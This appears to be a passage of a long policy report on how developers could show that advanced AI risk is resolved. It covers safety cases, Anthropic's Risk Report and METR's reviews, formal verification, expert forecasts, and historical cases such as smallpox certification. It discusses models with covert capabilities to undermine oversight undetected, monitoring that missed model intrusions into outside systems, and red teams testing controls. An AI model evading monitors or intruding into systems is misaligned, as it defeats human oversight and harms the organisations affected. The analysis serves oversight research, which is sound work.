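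Suppose a developer claims that a new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones, for example that the model gives no useful help with the hardest laboratory steps. The evidence might be a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. To argue that this evidence supports the claim, the developer assumes that would-be attackers are about as skilled as the novices.

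A defeater is a reason to think a step in the safety case fails. One defeater here is that a trained biologist might get much more out of the model than a novice would. The developer could run a second trial with biologists, or narrow its claim to novices. If it did neither, the decision-maker would have to weigh the remaining doubt.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. In an inability argument, the developer uses tests of what the system can do to argue that it could not cause one even if it tried. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop the system even if it were capable and hostile. Developers can test this by having a team play the hostile AI and try to get past the safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer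 claims that the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. Finally, once AI systems are credible advisers, people might defer to their judgement that a new system is safe, but they would first need a reason to trust them.

None of these arguments fits the applicants' claim well. The claim covers every level of capability that anyone reaches in ten years, so the applicants cannot argue that AI systems are too weak to cause serious harm. Safeguards work only while developers keep them switched on, and ending central control would let developers switch them off. One company's trustworthy model is no evidence that another company's model, trained differently, is trustworthy. The applicants would have to write a safety case for the whole world, including its laws, its defences and its most reckless developers, and engineers have no experience of that.

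### What safety engineers object to

Engineers who write safety cases for other machines think AI researchers have adopted the name but little of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI developers usually start a safety case when they have finished a model and want to release it. In other industries, engineers start the case at the design stage and keep revising it until they scrap the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. By the same standard, an AI developer's safety case should record choices such as removing material about weapons from the training data.

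Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which writing the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever people already plan to do. For example, a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway. After five years without an AI catastrophe, the council's staff could easily make the same assumption.

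The engineers' criticism is fair, but following their advice might achieve less for AI than it does for aircraft. Engine makers know which design choices matter because they have studied decades of failures. AI developers do not yet know which training choices make a model safe, so a careful record of those choices might prove little. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that outsiders cannot yet usefully check companies' claims, because the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence themselves and publish it, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

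Clymer and colleagues suggest accompanying the safety case with a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the British defence ministry have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The council would probably still find one useful. The project opposes the application and knows its own models' worst behaviour, so it could look for defeaters that the applicants had missed.

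Regulators also have to decide when a developer has done enough. In Britain, a developer must reduce a risk until the expense of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI, while noting that even a negligible chance of extinction seems infinitely severe. No expense is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the council would still need a tolerable level of risk, such as the applicants' 1 in 1,000.

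### Anthropic's attempt

The closest thing to a safety case for the most advanced AI is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). It appeared in August and covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" previously. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the change was due to recent cybersecurity incidents.

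In its report, Anthropic divides misalignment into known forms, unknown forms that would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown forms that would appear only in particular ones. For each, the risk is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. Anthropic argues that enough of these factors are small to keep the risk low. Some known forms certainly exist in its models, for instance, but Anthropic expects them to do little harm. An unknown form that affected behaviour in many situations could do much more harm, but Anthropic thinks tests or everyday use would probably have revealed it.

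The first of the report's eight claims is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", which would let them undermine oversight without detection. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The main evidence is that models perform badly when evaluators ask them to reason or act secretly, but a model that could do this might hide it. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less certain as models improve.

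Mowshowitz is less convinced that Anthropic would catch a model attempting something catastrophic. Anthropic argues that the model would probably have to try several times and that monitoring would detect at least one attempt. But the company did not notice its models' intrusions into outside organisations' systems until it searched old records. He also objects to the list of eight ways misalignment could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had already thought about how to prevent each of them, so its success with those eight is poor evidence about dangers it had not imagined.

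METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October and tentatively agreed that the risk was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

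METR had reached a similar verdict on a different danger, that AI might automate research and development and so lead to a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about this and agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

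A developer can therefore be right about the risk and still fail to prove it. If Anthropic had borne the burden of proof before a council that considered only the February report, it should have lost, even though the reviewers believed its conclusion. A council that could order more tests would have been more likely to reach the right answer.

Better access still left some questions open. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,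 to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### Why limited capability is a temporary reason

A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe even when its goals are bad and its safeguards are poor. But developers are trying to make models more capable, so this reason for safety disappears as they succeed.

Anthropic's way of dividing the risk illustrates the effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 0.5% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.2 × 0.005 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000, which is below the applicants' ceiling. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out the plan, while alignment and safeguards stay the same, the risk rises to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 20.

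The change could also be abrupt. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The report covers only models that were current at the time, and Anthropic had released newer ones by December.

The council should therefore ask why each earlier safety case succeeded. If the project had shown ten models in a row to be safe, mainly because each was too weak to be dangerous, the record would be evidence that weak AI is safe but almost no evidence that the project's safety method works. A single case that relied on good alignment, for a model that clearly could have caused a catastrophe, would be more relevant than all ten.

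### Proving that an AI is safe

A mathematical proof would not expire in this way, because a theorem stays true however capable an AI becomes. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to control AI that matches human abilities. In the part of their plan that Finke summarises, researchers would use interpretability tools to extract the algorithms a neural network has learned, then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets stated safety requirements.

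A computer can easily check a proof, even one that was very hard to find. A small checking program could block any code that lacks a valid proof, so people could let an untrusted AI find the proofs. The extraction step is the obvious weakness. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain models completely, and Anthropic's team made a similar change in December 2026.

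*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more general plan with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or that its chance of failing is below some limit. For an AI that runs an electricity grid, the world model would describe how power lines and generators respond to commands. The specification might require that no hospital lose power for more than a minute. If the verifier checked every command before the grid carried it out, nobody would need to understand how the AI chose it.

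But the proof applies only to the world model and the written specification. In 2017 the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, which protects most Wi-Fi networks. Other researchers had proved mathematically that its key exchange was secure. The attack made a device install the same key twice. This did not contradict the proof, which had not modelled when devices install keys.

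The applicants would have a much harder modelling problem. Their definition of catastrophe includes governments permanently losing the ability to shut down advanced AI, and nobody knows how to write that as a formula. A world model would also have to cover how people respond to persuasion, how enzymes behave in a cell and what rival governments do. A very capable AI searching for permitted actions might find one that the model wrongly classified as harmless. Andrew Dickson argues on similar grounds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are unlikely in the near term.

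Supporters of the approach accept that a guarantee is only as reliable as its world model. One partial answer is to make the model cautious, watch for events it did not predict, and switch to a simple backup system when one occurs. This is reasonable for a grid, where engineers have a backup and hours or days to correct the model, but less reassuring if the first unpredicted event is an AI taking over.

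AI has become extremely good at proving theorems, but this removes only one of the obstacles to proving that AI is safe, because no one has written down the theorem that would need proving. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the difficulty of algebraic calculations that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians had already stated VP ≠ VNP exactly, and it concerns only mathematical objects, so once a computer had checked the proof, no one needed to test it against the outside world.

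This also creates a problem for an idea Finke considers, which is to list mathematical problems whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe AI. If control ended once the problems were solved, it might end within months, because AI might solve them that quickly. Whoever wrote the list would have to be sure that it captured the whole danger, because they could no longer count on the mathematics taking a long time.

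Engineers could still prove narrower claims, such as that a chip will not run a large training job without a licence, assuming the chip works as designed and nobody has tampered with it. Such a proof would make some kinds of control less intrusive, and it would not require anyone to define catastrophe.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every safety case and every proof could contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters so much when someone claims that a disaster is very unlikely. The argument might use a false theory, leave something out of its model or contain an error in calculation. The total risk is therefore

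P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose the applicants' argument puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, and the council is 99% sure that the argument is sound. If it is flawed, the council would put the risk at 10%. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011. This is roughly 1 in 900, which is above the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, even though the risk given in the argument is ten times lower than the ceiling.

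The table shows how little the applicants would gain by claiming a smaller risk. It assumes throughout that the risk is 10% if the argument is flawed.

| Council's trust in the argument | Total risk if the argument gives 1 in 10,000 | Total risk if the argument gives 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 95% | 1 in 196 | 1 in 200 |
| 99% | 1 in 910 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

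The applicants could get below the ceiling with a claimed risk of 1 in 10,000 only if the council were about 99.1% sure of their argument. The METR reviewers believed Anthropic's conclusion but had far less confidence than that in its reasoning.

Although no argument is certain, this formula can still give a low total risk, because the risk if the argument is flawed can itself be tiny. A flawed argument that bicycles will not destroy the world is no reason to fear bicycles. For AI, the risk if the argument is flawed is the council's estimate before it heard the argument, and people disagree enormously about it. If that estimate were 1% instead of 10%, the total in the example would be about 1 in 5,000 and the applicants would succeed. Much of the dispute would therefore be about how dangerous AI seems to people who have heard no convincing argument either way.

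### Two calculations about the end of the world

Physicists have had to judge more than once whether an experiment might destroy the Earth. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it could not, and the Americans tested the first bomb in July 1945.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. They found that burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it. At the most worrying temperature, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but this figure relied on very pessimistic assumptions, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. They still concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because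 their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

They were right about the atmosphere, but weapons physicists made a serious mistake in another calculation. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT. Its designers had expected about 6 million because they assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The physicists were highly skilled and had strong reasons to get the yield right, so 99% trust in a calculation of this kind may be too high.

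Because of secrecy, very few people could look for a defeater in the ignition calculation before the test. A single AI project could have the same weakness if only its own staff had seen its models.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, received a much more open review. Some people feared that its collisions might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), John Ellis and colleagues replied that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at similar or higher energies for billions of years. They estimated that cosmic-ray collisions on Earth alone had already matched about 100,000 of the collider's full research programmes.

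A possible defeater for this argument was that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Old stars of both kinds still exist, which would be hard to explain if cosmic rays made dangerous black holes. Physicists also had theoretical reasons to expect any such black hole to evaporate almost immediately.

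Having several arguments helps a great deal if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose the council is 99% sure of each of two independent arguments, and either one alone would bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000. The chance that both are flawed is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 9,000, well below the ceiling.

The applicants would struggle to find arguments this independent. Many of Anthropic's claims depend on its models having no covert capabilities, so a mistake about that would weaken several of them at once. Physicists could also cite billions of years of cosmic ray collisions without a disaster, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

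Most of the physicists who wrote the collider review worked at CERN, the laboratory that was building the machine. A committee of outside scientists examined and endorsed their work, but critics could still object that physicists wanted the experiment to go ahead. Anyone who relies on experts to judge AI will face the same objection.

### Agreement among experts

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. Most scientists must agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it.

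The word "will" makes the first condition stricter than it may look, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that every developer would use it. The statement places the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence, but it does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree.

Katja Grace, Harlan Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that at least 38% saw a 10% or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. But the median was 10% among other respondents, who were asked only about such outcomes resulting from a failure to control AI. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the answers probably reflect the wording as well as people's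 considered views. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part.

Researchers at AI companies may have careers and shares that depend on continued development, while people who specialise in AI safety often chose the field because they were already worried about AI. Cotra points out that scientists outside the companies would be harmed by a loss of control but have less to gain from going faster. That is a reason to include them among the experts, though they would need access to evidence that companies now keep private.

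Another possibility is to ask people with a good record of predicting other things. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive explanations as well as for forecasts. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The table gives the median forecasts for AI and converts them to ten-year risks, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100.

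| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same risk over ten years | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 260 |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| The same risk over ten years | about 1 in 360 | about 1 in 60 |

If the applicants' claim concerned only extinction, they would meet the 1 in 1,000 ceiling with superforecasters as judges but not with AI experts. Their definition of catastrophe is closer to the second event, for which they would exceed the ceiling with either group. The forecasts date from 2022 and assume no declaration of safety, so they show how much the choice of judges matters, not how high the risk is today.

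No one has shown whether superforecasters or experts are better at forecasting advanced AI risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. Both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

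### What share is enough

Suppose the council asks 1,000 experts, and 900 put the risk at 1 in 10,000 while 100 put it at 10%. Most people would call 90% a broad consensus, and the median estimate is well below the ceiling. But the average is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1 in 100, which is about ten times the ceiling.

The arithmetic is the same as for a flawed argument, with the share of dissenting experts replacing the chance of a mistake. The average meets the ceiling only if no more than about 0.9% of the experts hold the pessimistic view. By comparison, John Cook and colleagues (2013) found that 97% of the climate papers that took a position on the cause of recent warming attributed it to people. If 3% of AI experts put the risk at 10%, their estimates alone would add 3 in 1,000 to the average.

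An average gives a small minority something close to a veto, which a few people who wanted control to continue could exploit by exaggerating. A median gives the minority no weight, even if they are right. Forecasters sometimes compromise by using the geometric mean of the odds, which is about 1 in 5,000 in this example. The applicants would win under the median and the geometric mean but lose under the average.

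Agreement is also worth less if the experts all rely on the same evidence. A thousand people who found the same safety case convincing may all have missed the same flaw. The council could learn more by asking separate groups to check particular steps, such as whether an auditing method finds planted flaws, than by asking everyone to vote on the overall risk.

### If experts never agree

The tournament suggests that discussion alone is unlikely to produce a consensus. Participants exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups' views on AI hardly converged. In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. After long discussion, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They also looked for events before 2030 that would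 change people's minds, but even the best they found would close only a small part of the gap.

If the disagreement lasts, the ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence* continues, perhaps for decades, and the most worried people can prolong it just by remaining unconvinced.

The second condition, public buy-in, addresses whether the risk is worth taking, though it would not resolve a dispute among scientists. Experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether to accept it, and the people exposed to it have a claim to make that decision. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none at all. No safety case, theorem or panel of experts could meet a literal demand for proof. Voters might accept less than proof if someone told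 them plainly how much risk remained and what they would get in return.

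## How dangers were declared over before: gene splicing, smallpox and Iraq's weapons

In the 1970s, biologists asked the American government to relax its rules on gene splicing, and the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to show that smallpox no longer existed. In 2003, Iraq tried to convince the United Nations that it had no banned weapons. Each time, the burden of proof fell mainly on those who wanted restrictions to end, as it might on those who ask for advanced AI risk to be declared resolved. The biologists and WHO succeeded, but Iraq failed even though its stockpiles were gone.

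### Gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from different organisms and often puts it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Such work relied on E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that SV40 might cause cancer in people.

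In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to postpone the most worrying experiments until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. They were acting on a potential risk that nobody had demonstrated. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the meeting's report (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

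Commenting on draft guidelines for recombinant DNA research, the philosopher Daniel Callahan asked whether scientists should have to show that the research was harmless or the public should have to show that it was harmful. He thought the "worriers" should get the benefit of the doubt. The draft, set out in the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, similarly called for containment to start high and come down only after a "substantiated change in the assessed risks". It also said that nobody should release an altered organism widely unless controlled tests left "no reasonable doubt of safety", which is close to the standard for a criminal conviction.

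Some experiments required a weakened form of E. coli in which no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. The drafters chose this limit because they could realistically measure it. By the rule of three, testing 300 million bacteria and finding no survivors would support it, and that many fit in a millilitre of dense culture. But the limit covered only survival, while the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had proposed testing the chances that an organism would escape, survive outside and then do harm.

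To test whether gene splicing could cause harm, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH designed a worst-case experiment. Their team put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice. Even a mild infection would leave antibodies in a mouse's blood. Time's *Doomsday* described one laboratory prepared for such tests, a sealed trailer with airlocks behind a barbed-wire fence.

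An opponent sued in May 1977 to stop the experiment. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, reports that in March 1978 a court refused to block it. The council would face the same objection, that a safety test can itself be dangerous, if the project wanted to build a stronger AI to study it. But if the suit had succeeded, scientists would have lost one of the few direct ways to show that the rules were too strict.

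The team reported in 1979 that mice that swallowed the altered bacteria did not become infected. Some forms of the spliced DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma virus itself. Supporters of the research found this reassuring. Critics replied that the team had tested only one virus in one weakened strain, and no bacteria that made hormones or toxins. Some had already raised broader worries. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1976 that new combinations of genes had received too little attention, and Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, warned of unknown ecological and evolutionary threats, which no experiment on mice could rule out.

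The results also came too late to decide the first relaxation of the rules. NIH's advisers had proposed looser rules in September 1977, after a workshop on the bacteria used in the research. Specialists in infectious disease thought the laboratory strain could not become a germ that causes epidemics, and Fredrickson regrets that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules had not consulted such specialists. The new rules, which NIH released in December 1978, exempted many experiments and allowed for their own eventual end.

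NIH had preferred guidelines to regulations partly because they would be easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. But Fredrickson says the guidelines were practically frozen for two and a half years. They had no procedure for revision, and NIH had to get each change through public hearings and environmental reviews.

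The scientists seem to have been right about the experiments they exempted. Nobody has traced an epidemic to them, and altered bacteria now make insulin for people with diabetes. But their record did not show that every use of gene splicing was safe. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding one gene to mousepox virus enabled it to kill even some vaccinated mice. The applicants' claim covers every developer and every use of AI, so it is more like the broad claim about gene splicing, which nobody established.

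### Smallpox

The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. Governments would continue routine vaccination unless WHO could convince them that the disease was gone. Vaccination was expensive and killed about one in every million first-time recipients. Many health officials had doubted that eradication was possible.

*The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in WHO's history of the campaign, explains why the biology of smallpox made it possible to prove the disease was gone. The virus could not persist in any other species, and it did not lie dormant in people. People rarely caught it without symptoms, and those who did never passed it on. A thorough search that found no sick people was therefore enough to show that there was no smallpox.

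Yellow fever shows how much depended on the first of these facts. The Rockefeller Foundation's health commission chose it for worldwide eradication in 1915, but in the mid-1930s researchers realised that animals carried the virus too, which made the goal hopeless.

Symptoms of smallpox also appeared within about two weeks of infection, so the disease could survive only as an unbroken chain of mostly visible cases. If each person infected the next after three weeks, a chain lasting two years would contain about 35 cases. Even if the authorities had only a 10% chance of hearing about each case, they would have a 0.9^35, or about 2.5%, chance of missing all 35. This assumes the chances are independent, which they would not be if a whole chain stayed within one neglected district. But the virus would soon run out of people to infect in remote places, and in cities it would cause too many cases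 to miss.

Before declaring smallpox eradicated, WHO required two years without a case in countries that were actively looking. This was cautious, since no outbreak had gone unnoticed for more than 34 weeks after officials thought the disease had stopped spreading. In the last countries to be rid of smallpox, searchers went house to house nationwide, and supervisors revisited some areas to check their work. Laboratories tested nearly 9,000 specimens in 1978 and 1979 and found no smallpox.

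The searchers could also check that they would have found smallpox if it had been there. The severe form scarred most survivors' faces, so teams in Africa examined children up to the age of 15. Some of the older ones had lived through the last epidemics, so a team that found no scars had probably not looked properly. The mild form rarely left scars, so where it had been common, officials checked that their system was picking up chickenpox, which people often confused with it. Health services in West Africa had noticed outbreaks of Lassa fever and Ebola within a year, so they were unlikely to have missed smallpox for six years.

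In parts of India, health officers faced punishment if smallpox appeared in their districts, so some suppressed reports. Rewards gave their junior staff a reason to report cases anyway. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 for a confirmed case of smallpox caught from another person, and nobody collected it.

WHO also had a stake in the result, so it left the judgement to commissions of outside experts. The first, for South America, set a bad example because a senior Brazilian health official chaired it, and its members examined the records superficially and recommended that vaccination continue anyway. Later commissions rarely included officials from the country under review, but often had members from neighbouring countries, which had the most to lose from a mistake. These commissions could conclude only that they were satisfied, or that they would be once the country had taken specific further steps.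 A doubtful member therefore could not keep asking for more evidence without saying what would be enough.

WHO took special measures in 79 countries to confirm that smallpox was gone, and accepted signed statements from the rest. A global commission certified the eradication of smallpox in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it on 8 May 1980.

The commission defined eradication as the end of smallpox's natural spread, deliberately leaving out virus kept in laboratory freezers. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox in an outbreak linked to a university laboratory studying the virus. She died the following month. Because of its definition, the commission treated the outbreak like one imported from abroad. WHO did not think anyone could verify that every laboratory had destroyed its stocks. In 2014, workers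 found forgotten vials of the virus in a government storeroom near Washington.

WHO's 1980 declaration that smallpox had been eradicated was right, although its evidence was incomplete. Officials had believed that smallpox stopped spreading in China around 1960, and WHO learned only in 1984 of outbreaks there in the mid-1960s. If the declaration had been wrong, governments could have started vaccinating again.

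### Iraq's weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to disclose and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. In November 2002, *Resolution 1441* gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" and 30 days to make a full declaration. Iraq had to hand over anything that remained or provide convincing evidence that it was gone.

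It was reasonable to put the burden of proof on Iraq, because it had the records and the witnesses and had hidden its biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. But its December 2002 declaration contained little new information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*.

Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led the UN team that looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles in Iraq. *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) reports that the team carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites in 11 weeks. It found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared. It also found that one type of missile could exceed the permitted range of 150 kilometres. By 7 March, Iraq had accepted that it must destroy those missiles, according to the United Nations (2003).

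The main problem was material that the inspectors could not account for. One Iraqi document suggested that this included about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the material existed, but he could not rule it out. Iraq said that it had destroyed its banned weapons itself in 1991, without inspectors present. It proposed technical tests to confirm the quantities of anthrax and nerve-agent ingredients it had destroyed, but Blix's experts doubted that anyone could measure how much Iraq had poured into the ground years earlier. Iraq also supplied the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons. Destroying the weapons in secret had made it almost impossible for Iraq to meet its burden of proof.

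The missing records were much weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose an official was 80% sure that Iraq had large stockpiles, or odds of 4 to 1. If the records were as likely to be missing after secret destruction as after concealment, their absence should not have changed those odds. The inspections were more informative. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding nothing when stockpiles existed, finding nothing would have cut the odds to 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. A second, equally informative round in new places would have cut the probability to about 26%.

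The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, before the inspectors had finished. In June, UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reported that Blix still had no evidence of continuing weapons programmes and would not assume that material existed just because it was unaccounted for. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group found no credible sign that production had resumed.

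According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the survey group found that Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had been deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq had such weapons, mainly to deter Iran. It also found that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether their country had them. A country with an advanced AI programme might likewise prefer its rivals not to know how limited that programme was.

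Iraq had not met its burden of proof, but that did not prove that it had the weapons. The governments that went to war conflated these two questions, which Blix had kept separate. The council could make the same mistake if it turned down the applicants. A rejection would mean only that they had not shown AI to be safe enough, so the project could not fairly cite it as proof of danger when asking for more power.

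Even if inspectors had found that Iraq had no weapons, it could have made them later. The Iraq Survey Group believed that Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. Blix said that disarmament could be quick if Iraq cooperated, but that monitoring to prevent new weapons would continue until the Security Council ended it.

### The three cases compared

| | Gene splicing | Smallpox | Iraq |
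|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to show what | Scientists: that experiments were safe enough for looser rules | WHO and national health services: that the disease had stopped spreading | Iraq: that it had given up its banned weapons |
| Main evidence | Experience, expert judgement and laboratory tests | Active searches, specimens and checks on the searchers | Declarations, inspections and records |
| Standard | A substantiated change in the assessed risk | Two years without a case under active surveillance | Full disclosure and convincing evidence of destruction |
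| Result | Looser rules from January 1979 | Eradication declared in 1980 | Burden not met; invasion in 2003 |
| Was the conclusion right? | Apparently, for the exempted experiments | Yes, for natural spread | No, for the governments that concluded Iraq had stockpiles |

WHO's case that smallpox was gone was by far the strongest of the three, and only WHO knew in advance where the danger could be, what it would look like and how long to wait.

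### Which conditions hold for AI

Smallpox could spread only in people, but a stolen or secretly copied AI model could be on any suitable computer. Better algorithms would also let dangerous systems run on equipment that nobody had thought worth inspecting. That equipment would be a new reservoir, like the animals that carried yellow fever.

WHO's historians note that the absence of visible illness would have been useless as a test for tuberculosis, which people can carry for years without becoming ill. A dangerous AI may be more like tuberculosis than smallpox, because it could behave well until it has a good opportunity to do harm. AI also has no known incubation period, so the council could not calculate how many years without an incident would be enough.

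The danger from AI also keeps changing. WHO was looking for one well-studied virus, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Gene splicing is a closer comparison, because scientists kept making new combinations of genes. Rather than test every combination, they based much of their argument on the weakness of the bacteria that carried the genes. They had little reason to switch to other bacteria, because the laboratory strain was familiar and convenient. The applicants could argue that some standard safety method makes a wide range of models safe. But unlike the biologists, developers might have a strong reason to abandon the standard method once central control ended.

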